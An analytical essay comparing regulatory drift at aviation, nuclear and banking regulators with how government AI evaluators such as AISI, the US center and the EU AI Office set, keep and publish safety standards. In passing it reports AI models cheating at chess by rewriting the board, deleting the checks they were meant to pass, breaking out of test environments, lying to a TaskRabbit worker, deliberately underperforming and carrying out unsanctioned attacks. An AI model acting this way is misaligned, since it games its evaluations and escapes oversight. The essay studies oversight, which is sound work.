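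The commission called the accident "manmade" and said that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators. In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa also blamed habits in Japanese culture, such as deference to authority. But officials at American agencies also gave companies more time, despite having a very different culture. A more convincing explanation is that NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator in September 2012.

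### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so nervous customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, published its own review of the failure in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, or formal notices of problems it had yet to fix, about three times as many as its peers. The problems included weaknesses in its plans for coping with a sudden loss of deposits. Despite these problems, examiners had rated the bank's management satisfactory through 2021.

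The Fed came to let known problems remain unsolved for longer. Examiners lowered the bank's management rating in 2022 and began to prepare an enforcement action. They also planned to lower its rating for interest rate risk, but the bank collapsed before they had finished the enforcement action or changed that rating.

The bank also changed one of its own standards. When its model showed in 2022 that it was breaching its limits on interest rate risk, it changed the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. The breach disappeared from the calculations, although the bank still held the same bonds. Some NASA managers had reasoned similarly when they argued that a cracked turbine blade should not count as a failure.

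Some of the Fed's leniency was deliberate. In 2018, Congress relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and the Fed relaxed them further the following year. Those decisions were public, so they do not count as drift. But in Barr's review, supervisors also said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. They could not point to a written policy that required this, and had picked it up from internal discussions and from watching their colleagues. The bank also tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the Fed was slow to adjust its supervision.

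The review put most of the blame on the bank's managers and directors, but also concluded that supervisors had failed to see how vulnerable the bank was and had not pushed hard enough when they found problems. However, the Fed was judging itself, and Barr favored stricter rules than his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Quarles disputed that his policies were responsible. The open findings and the unfinished enforcement action are on record, but the evidence of pressure on staff comes mostly from interviews after the collapse.

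Fourteen years earlier, in 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, had similarly told the New York Fed that its examiners were too deferential to banks and reluctant to disagree openly. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The San Francisco Fed supervised Silicon Valley Bank, so the two reports describe different examiners.

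### Legal powers and permanent staff

All these regulators had permanent staff and years of records. They could also have done more than they did:

| Case | What the regulator could have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX after the first crash | ground the planes | sent instructions to pilots and waited for a fix |
| Washington helicopter routes | move or close the route | left it in place |
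| Davis-Besse | order an immediate shutdown | agreed to a later inspection |
| Fukushima | press TEPCO to finish its safety review | let the deadline pass |
| Silicon Valley Bank | take enforcement action sooner | issued findings and prepared an action that came too late |

Japan is a partial exception. Until 2012, the law did not clearly allow the regulator, NISA, to force old reactors to meet new standards, so the agency had to rely heavily on persuasion. But the commission found that NISA had barely tried to persuade TEPCO to prepare for a large tsunami.

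Legal powers matter once a regulator has decided to act. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, though China, the European Union and Canada had moved first. After the Washington collision, the agency restricted helicopter flights immediately and removed the dangerous part of the route from its charts within seven weeks. An evaluator like AISI could not have ordered any of these measures. But having such powers did not make officials treat the earlier warnings as a reason to use them.

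Having the power to act may even have made it harder for regulators to recognize a problem. If the NRC had decided that Davis-Besse was unsafe, it would have had to close the plant and defend the decision against an angry company. If NISA had admitted that the tsunami defenses were inadequate, people would have asked why it had let the reactors run. An official who expects a finding to lead to lawsuits, lost power supplies or cancelled flights has a reason to ask for a little more evidence first. An evaluator with no power over releases has less reason to worry about the consequences of its findings, although it still has to worry about losing access to models. These cases are therefore most relevant to the EU AI Office and any American regulator that Congress creates with the power to block a model.

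In several cases, the regulator waited for proof of danger when it should have asked for proof of safety. The NRC's inspector general explicitly identified this problem, and supervisors at the Fed described a milder version. The FAA did something similar after the first MAX crash. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, defended the decision not to ground the planes by telling Congress that officials had not known the root cause. That reasoning would let planes keep flying for as long as the agency did not understand a crash. Dickson later acknowledged in writing that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

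For an AI evaluator, the equivalent would be a gradual change in how it handles models that sometimes break out of their test environments. At first, staff might ask the developer to show why such a model is safe to release. A few models later, they might report only that they had found no evidence of serious harm. That report could be accurate, but its readers would not know that staff had stopped asking developers to show why their models were safe.

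Measurement failures mattered less than one might expect. The FAA had recorded thousands of close encounters, and its estimate after the Lion Air crash was alarming even with a generous assumption about pilots. The Fed knew that the bank had 31 problems to fix. Officials had the information in these cases, as they did about the foam that doomed Columbia, but they misjudged what was serious or responded too slowly.

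Pressure from industry can't explain every case either. It was strong in Japan and clearly mattered at Boeing and Davis-Besse. But the controllers in Washington were mostly trying to keep a crowded airport running, and the Army, whose helicopters they accommodated, was not a paying customer.

### Reasons to be cautious about the cases

Like the shuttle accidents, these cases are well documented because something went wrong, so they can't show how often tolerating a warning is a mistake or how often legal powers and experienced staff have prevented a disaster. To measure either, researchers would need a sample of warnings chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, which inquiries don't collect.

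Hindsight also makes the important warnings stand out. The Fed's comparison suggests that similar banks had about ten open findings each, and most of those banks did not fail. An examiner in 2022 would have seen many banks with unsolved problems and had to work out which was in real danger. Thirty-one findings should have attracted attention, but they did not show that a run on the bank was coming. The number of close encounters around Washington is also hard to interpret on its own. Homendy pointed out that the lack of a standard measure made it difficult to compare risk between locations, so even the investigators could not easily say how unusual the airport was.

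Flying also became much safer under the regulator responsible for two of these failures. In a 2018 fact sheet quoted by the House Transportation Committee, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Only one passenger died on an American airline between 2010 and 2018. Both MAX crashes happened abroad, so they would not have changed these figures, and better aircraft and training explain some of the improvement. But such a record would be surprising if the agency's standards had been slipping in every area.

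More likely, the FAA remained strict about most dangers but became lax about a few, such as new software in an old design and near misses with helicopters. The committee thought the good safety record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. If so, a regulator can improve overall while becoming too relaxed about a particular fault, and its general safety record will show little sign of the problem.

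## How can drift be told apart from learning?

An evaluator that never changed its standards would also make mistakes. Early fears can prove wrong, and staff who have tested 30 models should know better than beginners which faults matter. If they stop raising an alarm when a model deletes the checks it was supposed to pass, they may have grown used to the behavior, or they may have discovered that the checks were broken and no legitimate solution could pass them. In either case, an outsider sees only that the behavior no longer causes concern.

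The proposal at NASA to count turbine blades in the shuttle engine as failures only if they broke, not if they cracked, could have been drift or learning. Feynman noted that the FAA, which counted any crack as a failure, was considering allowing for the time a crack takes to grow. But it would do so only after careful analysis, using established models and thoroughly tested materials, within a known range of experience. The shuttle engine met none of these conditions, so NASA could not know whether the change was safe.

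### Four questions about a changed standard

Four questions help to separate drift from learning:

- Did the evaluator say beforehand what would make it change the standard?
- Did it have new evidence about the risk itself?
- Would equally good evidence pointing the other way have made it stricter?
- Did it announce the change?

Stating in advance what would justify changing a standard makes it harder to invent a reason later. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends sorting AI systems by expected harm and deciding in advance how to respond to each category. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and let outside experts review them. One such assumption is that a model that fails a practice task could not do the dangerous task which the practice task represents. If someone later disproves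 a published assumption, anyone can see why the standard has to change.

Evidence about the risk itself includes an experiment showing that a fault can't lead to harm, but not the fact that every model has the fault or that fixing it would delay a release.

Asking about evidence that points the other way helps reveal when people are counting only favorable results. When critics complained that NASA's 1,375-second limit for turbine blades left no safety margin, its defenders pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. The limit was less than half that time, so it looked cautious. But Feynman found that two other turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. An evaluator can guard against this by asking, before it sees a result, what result would make it stricter. If nobody can think of one, the decision probably isn't based on the evidence.

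Announcing a change to a standard lets other people challenge it. An evaluator that quietly relaxes a standard for a good reason may have learned something, but nobody outside can check whether it
has.

### What a clean record can prove

People often relax because nothing terrible has happened yet. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of disaster, and the trials are independent. The chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, statisticians usually set this equal to 5%:

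(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because it hasn't harmed a patient so far.

The shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident without losing a crew. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 3/24, or 12.5%, and the exact calculation gives 11.7%, so the record was compatible with a risk of nearly one in eight on every flight. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000, the risk NASA's managers believed in, would have required about 300,000 safe flights.

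The real risk was apparently close to that bound. A NASA study put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a 2011 news report on collectSPACE, a space history site. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights safely. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed its main causes. The big improvements came after the accidents exposed those causes.

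However, an upper bound is not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using these bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions, and recommends using everything else known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the result too pessimistic. NASA had plenty of other information, including the burned seals and its range safety officer's finding that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 4%. Feynman thought 2% more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1% with special care. An AI evaluator can similarly learn more from near misses, such as a model that breaks out of a test environment but does no damage, than from the number of models that have not caused a catastrophe.

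O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, explains that the rule of three also requires independent trials with a constant probability. Successive AI models don't meet that condition. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating AI risk, allows the risk to change with the model, its data, its computing power and how people use it. Suppose the chance of disaster grows by a fifth with each new model. After 24 safe models, the upper bound on the risk from the 25th is about 52%, compared with 12% if the risk were constant.

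A longer record would not help if the risk kept growing at that rate. The bound for the next model would still be about 52% after 124 safe models, because the early ones were so much less dangerous that their safety is almost no evidence about the latest. The growth rate is invented, and the true risk could fall if safeguards improve faster than abilities. But an evaluator would have to show that they had, which a clean record alone can't do. There may not be time to build a long record, since Barnett and Thiergart think AI models could become dangerous within a few generations.

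### Added to what?

An evaluator can also become more tolerant by comparing each model with an increasingly dangerous world. Marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what is already available, is often the right thing to measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model anyone can download adds little danger if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and widespread. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors measuring marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. It recommends expressing the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it finds that for many risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems.

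*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines for judging how much risk a model adds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They warned that with a post-AI baseline, each model may seem to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

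Suppose a government will tolerate three extra serious cyberattacks a year because of AI, and each new model makes one more possible. An evaluator that compares each release with the models already available will pass every release, because each adds only one attack. If it used the world before AI as the baseline instead, it would fail the fourth release, which brings the total to four extra attacks a year.

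A post-AI baseline can make equally dangerous models look progressively safer. Suppose five developers each independently have a 20% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The total risk is 67%. The first developer adds 20 percentage points, the second adds 16, and the fifth adds only about 8, because the first four already make the catastrophe more likely than not.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. It especially criticizes comparing each new open-weight model with the previous one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

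OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and to acknowledge the change publicly.

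This policy does well on two of the four questions, because OpenAI stated its conditions in advance and promised an announcement. It does worse on the other two, because a rival's carelessness is not evidence that OpenAI's own model is safer, and the clause covers only rivals with weaker safeguards, so it can't make OpenAI stricter. Williams and colleagues also doubt that the overall risk would stay the same. Criminals might not know about the rival's model, or might do more damage by using both. Accidents would probably increase with the number of people using poorly protected models.

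The best baseline depends on who is asking. A developer deciding whether to release a model can reasonably ask whether holding it back would prevent any harm, and a post-AI baseline helps answer that. A government can set rules for every developer at once, so it needs its evaluator to report both the risk the latest model adds and whether the total risk is still tolerable.

Evaluators can build a pre-AI baseline for some risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment to estimate how likely each part of a harmful scenario is without AI language models, and then how much those models add. This works less well for loss of control over AI, which has no pre-AI history. To judge how often software agents break out of their test environments in pursuit of a goal, for example, an evaluator has to compare today's rate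 with the first models' rate or with a fixed limit.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have been setting the limits themselves, and too loosely. Their main comparison is with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and let others decide which ones society would accept.

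No government has led a comparable public decision about AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the industry has meanwhile replaced demanding safety standards with vague ones and justified this by pointing to a race with China. They call this "safety revisionism". Engineers in established industries rate safety systems on four levels by how often they may fail when needed, from 1–10% of the time at the least demanding level to 0.001–0.01% at the most. An AI developer's claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" includes no such figure. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticize AISI for testing general capabilities instead of testing whether a system is safe for a particular use.

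Their complaint describes a different problem from drift, because AI never had an agreed limit to drift from. But without an agreed limit, nobody can show that an evaluator has moved it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) supports part of their case, reporting that established standards typically use explicit methods to set tolerable risk, whereas AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds.

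Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military systems, and their remedy suits those best. An army can set a maximum failure rate for software that identifies targets, then test whether the software meets it. A general-purpose model has no single use, and testers couldn't tell from its failure rate in one job whether it could help someone attack a power station. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss as speculative some of the abilities that worry AI safety researchers, but AISI has since measured several of these, including the ability to attack simulated company networks.

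### Marking old work again

An examiner who marks hundreds of essays may gradually become harsher or more lenient, which researchers call rater drift. Average marks can't reveal it, because the students may have changed too. Exam boards can check for drift by mixing old essays in with the new ones and having examiners mark them all without knowing which are old or what marks those first received.

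A statistical model can then separate the examiner from the student. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, developed a model in which a student's chance of success depends on ability and difficulty, and later researchers added the examiner's severity. In its simplest form, the chance P that an examiner passes an answer is given by

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty − severity.

If a student's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, an examiner with a severity of 0 will pass the answer 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 1 will pass it 50%. To estimate severity, researchers need some answers that several examiners have marked, or that one examiner has marked twice. Otherwise, they can't tell a harsh examiner with strong students from a lenient one with weak students.

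An AI evaluator has the same problem when it flags transcripts for misbehavior. Flags may become rarer because models behave better, because the tasks offer less temptation, or because scorers let more borderline cases pass. When staff re-score old transcripts, the models' behavior and the tasks are the same as before, so any consistent change in the scores must come from the scoring.

In this invented example, an evaluator re-scores 200 old transcripts blind. Staff flagged 60 of them at first but only 42 the second time:

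| | Flagged on re-scoring | Not flagged on re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at first | 36 | 24 |
| Not flagged at first | 6 | 134 |

Scorers are never perfectly consistent, so some changes are normal. But if the standard had stayed the same, they should have added about as many flags as they dropped. McNemar's test compares the 24 dropped flags with the 6 added ones and ignores the 170 transcripts whose scores did not change:

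(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8.

Chance would produce a value this high about once in 1,000 times. The scorers now flag 70% as many transcripts as before. If they flag 30% of the newest models' transcripts, the rate by the original standard would be roughly 43%, assuming that they have become as lenient with new transcripts as with old ones. A reader would conclude that nothing had changed, because the old models' transcripts were also first flagged at a rate of 30%.

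McNemar's test can show that the standard changed, but not whether it should have. To find out, someone has to read the 24 transcripts that lost their flags. The scorers have probably learned something if they can point to a fact they missed the first time, such as an instruction that allowed the model to delete a file, but they have probably drifted if they explain that models do this all the time.

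### AISI's paper on scheming

In the 1970s, the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he had hoped would learn sign language. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange. Terrace was right to raise the standard, because other researchers had counted far too many signs as language.

In July 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, argued that research on AI scheming was repeating these mistakes. Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The paper criticized researchers for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models as if they had human intentions.

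In a well-known anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the site and done the browsing. In a study of models that deliberately underperformed, researchers had told or trained the models to do so, so the results mostly showed that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues recommended measuring how often a behavior occurs, adding proper controls and considering preregistration.

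A generous reader would see this as scientific rigor. The team did not claim that scheming was impossible or unlikely, and wanted better methods because it took the danger seriously. It also accepted strong evidence. One study had counted unexpected chess moves as possible cheating, though they might have been bad play. The team still agreed that OpenAI's o3 often cheated, since the model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI researchers were also defining hypotheses in advance for their own experiments.

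A more suspicious reader would see the paper as demanding stronger evidence before anyone raises an alarm. Nearly all its examples are possible false alarms, and it covers much less about how poor methods could miss real scheming. The team also rejected the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the consequences could be catastrophic. That is a good rule for deciding what is true, but weaker evidence can justify precautions. If ignoring real scheming would do 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of scheming is above 1%. An evaluator that waited for publishable proof before taking precautions would repeat the NRC's mistake at Davis-Besse.

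People who already doubted the danger also found the paper useful. Transformer reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited it as showing that scheming tests had "a flawed methodology". Sören Mindermann, a co-author of one of the studies it discussed, replied that the criticisms did not apply to all the research, and that fast-changing models required quick exploratory work as well as rigorous experiments. Summerfield and colleagues had acknowledged both points, but they thought the field favored speed too much.

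Judged by the four questions, the paper looks more like rigor than drift. The team published its reasons, described what better evidence would look like, and did not relax any AISI threshold. It had no new evidence that models were less likely to scheme, but it did not claim that the risk had fallen. It is less clear whether AISI would be as demanding about reassuring results. When its monitor later found no model openly reasoning about underperforming, the paper's approach would have called for checking how often the monitor catches a model that really is doing so. If a future study of scheming has the controls and measured rates that the team asked for, AISI will need a good reason to demand anything more.

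## How dependent are today's government AI evaluators?

Government evaluators depend on two groups of people. Developers usually decide whether an evaluator sees a model before release, while politicians control its budget, its leadership and sometimes what it may publish. This was the position of the three main bodies in early December 2026:

| | AISI | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
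| Access to models | voluntary | voluntary | can demand it and seek fines for refusal |
| Publishing | publishes findings and names models | stopped publishing most model assessments in June, on the administration's orders | may publish, but must protect trade secrets |
| Money | UK government, with developers contributing to some joint projects | Congress, about $10 million a year | EU budget |
| Political superior | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | European Commission |

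### The September interruption

AISI cannot compel developers to hand over their models, and at first some did not. Leading companies agreed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing, but the following year a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to get some of them, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies responsible, according to Wired-Gov.

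Access then improved. In a May 2026 parliamentary debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, a minister called AISI one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

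Anthropic had apparently already complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only certain US organizations could use the model, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, interpreted this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that AISI had regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two news reports. The interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had held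 back Mythos 5.1 before the first report, and the second concerned permission to share models. AISI may have received the models later.

Anthropic had worked with AISI for years but seems to have set that relationship aside when its own government asked. There is no sign that AISI lost access because of its findings. Milder reports would not have preserved its access, so this problem differs from that of an evaluator softening its findings to please a developer.

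British ministers now have another reason to stay on good terms with Washington, and they might prefer that AISI not embarrass the American administration. The effect looks limited so far. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation just as the White House restored access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can no longer count on early access to models and should develop other kinds of work. They suggest researching ways to verify what AI systems are doing, which would make the institute less reliant on early access. They also suggest helping to build Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that test and certify AI for others. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Helping to build it could create a new conflict of interest,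 because AISI would be promoting an industry as well as testing models. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar problem because it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### What MPs found missing

Two days after the Telegraph's report, the Commons committee responsible for business and science questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI, among other subjects. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees testified first, and AISI appeared last, alongside senior government officials, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

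The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on November 18. It calls AISI's work "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The first is that the country has not defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. AISI had begun work on thresholds in its first year, but the committee thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI would still need someone else to make those decisions even if it had perfect access to every model.

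The committee also found that the government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt their deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents or provide evidence that a model is safe before release, and nobody independently verifies their safety claims. Controls on how companies train and use models internally are weak, and safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models, are insufficient. The last two gaps concern legal liability and whistleblower protection.

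The committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". In such a dispute, the developer can still release the model.

Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, so these criticisms are hard to dismiss as partisan. They are mostly about the law and do not show that AISI has softened any finding.

A legal right of access would have limits too. The committee noted that most of the leading models are built by American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company in Anthropic's position in September would have had to choose between obeying British law and doing what the White House asked.

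Ministers had not committed to new powers by the time of the September dispute. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the committee's chair that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions". On October 12, the day after the Telegraph reported that access was back, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI has never been a regulator, so the statement described no change in its role, though it could look like a concession.

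### American agreements and European powers

The US center also relies on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new ones. The government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. That month, the Commerce Department deleted a webpage about the three new agreements without explanation, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

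In practice, an American developer has a strong reason to cooperate, because the government that asks to test its model can also restrict access to it, as it did with Anthropic's in June. Britain has no comparable power over a company based in San Francisco. The American center therefore depends less on developers' goodwill than its legal position suggests, although its leverage comes from officials elsewhere in the government.

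Only the EU AI Office can legally require access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through an API (the interface that outside software uses) or other technical means, including the source code. It must give reasons and set a deadline. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing, provided they are independent of AI developers.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses a valid request for access from its AI Office. A company that disliked the Office's last report therefore cannot lawfully retaliate by withholding access for the next one. Britain and the United States have no comparable protection.

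But the EU's power is weakest before release, when AISI does much of its most useful testing. The law's main obligations apply to models that developers place on the EU market. A model available only to selected American organizations, as Mythos 5.1 was at first, would probably fall outside them. European officials will still want developers' cooperation, since a developer can obey a formal request while offering little other help.

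The Office has had its full enforcement powers for only four months. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and banks have often been slow to use theirs, and a large fine against an American AI company would be a major political decision as well as a legal one.

### Who may publish?

In June 2026, Trump administration officials ordered the US center to pause public reports on the models it tested. The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out the president's new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office asked developers in September to keep new models from AISI, the center's British counterpart.

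The June order may have had a security reason. Officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and a detailed assessment might show an attacker which model to choose. But AISI deals with this risk by leaving out sensitive details and publishing the rest.

The pause also seemed to outlast its original purpose. The executive order called for a voluntary testing framework, which the White House said it had finalized on August 3. Congress began asking that month why the center's reports had stopped. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story, reported that the center was still not publishing its research.

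In July, the center and AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and in late November the center published draft guidance for other evaluators. Neither publication described how a new American model behaves.

The testing framework was secret too. The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It invited AI companies to review the framework, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), but the public still could not read it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

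If officials loosened the framework next year, outsiders would have no original version to compare with the new one. It makes sense to hide the exact questions from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass. But that doesn't justify hiding the framework from outsiders when the companies were invited to look at it.

AISI has more freedom in practice. It published its finding about unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, and no order to stop publishing has come to light. In September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Some were reported by "the AI Security Institute itself", which suggests that AISI will disclose at least some of its own embarrassments. But its freedom depends largely on ministers' continued support, because no law requires it to publish every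 serious finding.

The EU AI Office has to protect companies' trade secrets, so some of its technical findings may never become public, though the Commission could still describe a fault and explain its decision. The Commission has not had its powers long enough to establish how much it will usually reveal.

### Money from governments and developers

The US center receives $10 million a year from Congress, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an AP story carried by ABC News. Transformer also counted money from a federal loan, which brought the center's 2026 total to about $15 million, and put AISI's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons suggest that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the center.

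A small budget can make an evaluator more dependent on developers even if they pay it nothing. If the center can't afford to run a long test, it has to rely on the company's results or leave the question open. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is some evidence that developers don't want a weak evaluator. However, a company might also prefer a well-funded voluntary evaluator to a regulator that could block its models.

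AISI is funded by the British government, which also wants the AI industry to grow. The October 2026 Budget package included £120 million for AISI, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, and another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package as a way to help British AI companies expand as well as to protect the country.

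OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). These resources may not be cash and could include computing power or access to models. The package lists biosecurity separately from AISI, so the contribution does not go to the institute. But a large government project now depends partly on two of the companies AISI tests, so ministers may not want a public argument with either.

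AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research into making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among its first backers in 2025, and OpenAI joined later. The grants go mainly to outside researchers, and AISI's testers do not depend on them for their salaries. This funding creates a much weaker dependence on developers than the one in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

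The British government has broader partnerships with the same companies. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. The agreements are not legally binding, and they combine cooperation on safety with plans to use AI in public services and encourage economic growth. A critical AISI report could therefore cause trouble for officials who are trying to buy a company's products or attract its investment, even if those officials never speak to the testers.

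### People who change sides

Evaluators need people who know how advanced models work, and many of those people have worked for developers. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US center, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

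Evaluators who used to work at an AI company may know where its tests are weak, but they may also share its assumptions or hope to return to a better-paid job there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. The Commons committee said AISI's work depends partly on access to such people. AISI can't easily avoid these risks by refusing to hire from the industry, because it would lose much of the expertise it needs.

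Prominent people have also moved from government to developers. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to a global lobbying role. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA is separate from AISI, so the appointment is stronger evidence of Anthropic's close links with government than of influence over AISI's tests.

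These moves do not establish that anyone changed a finding. In the American banking study, the states whose examiners most often went to work in finance were stricter. AI testers may behave differently, but finding out would require comparing their reports, not just listing their former employers.

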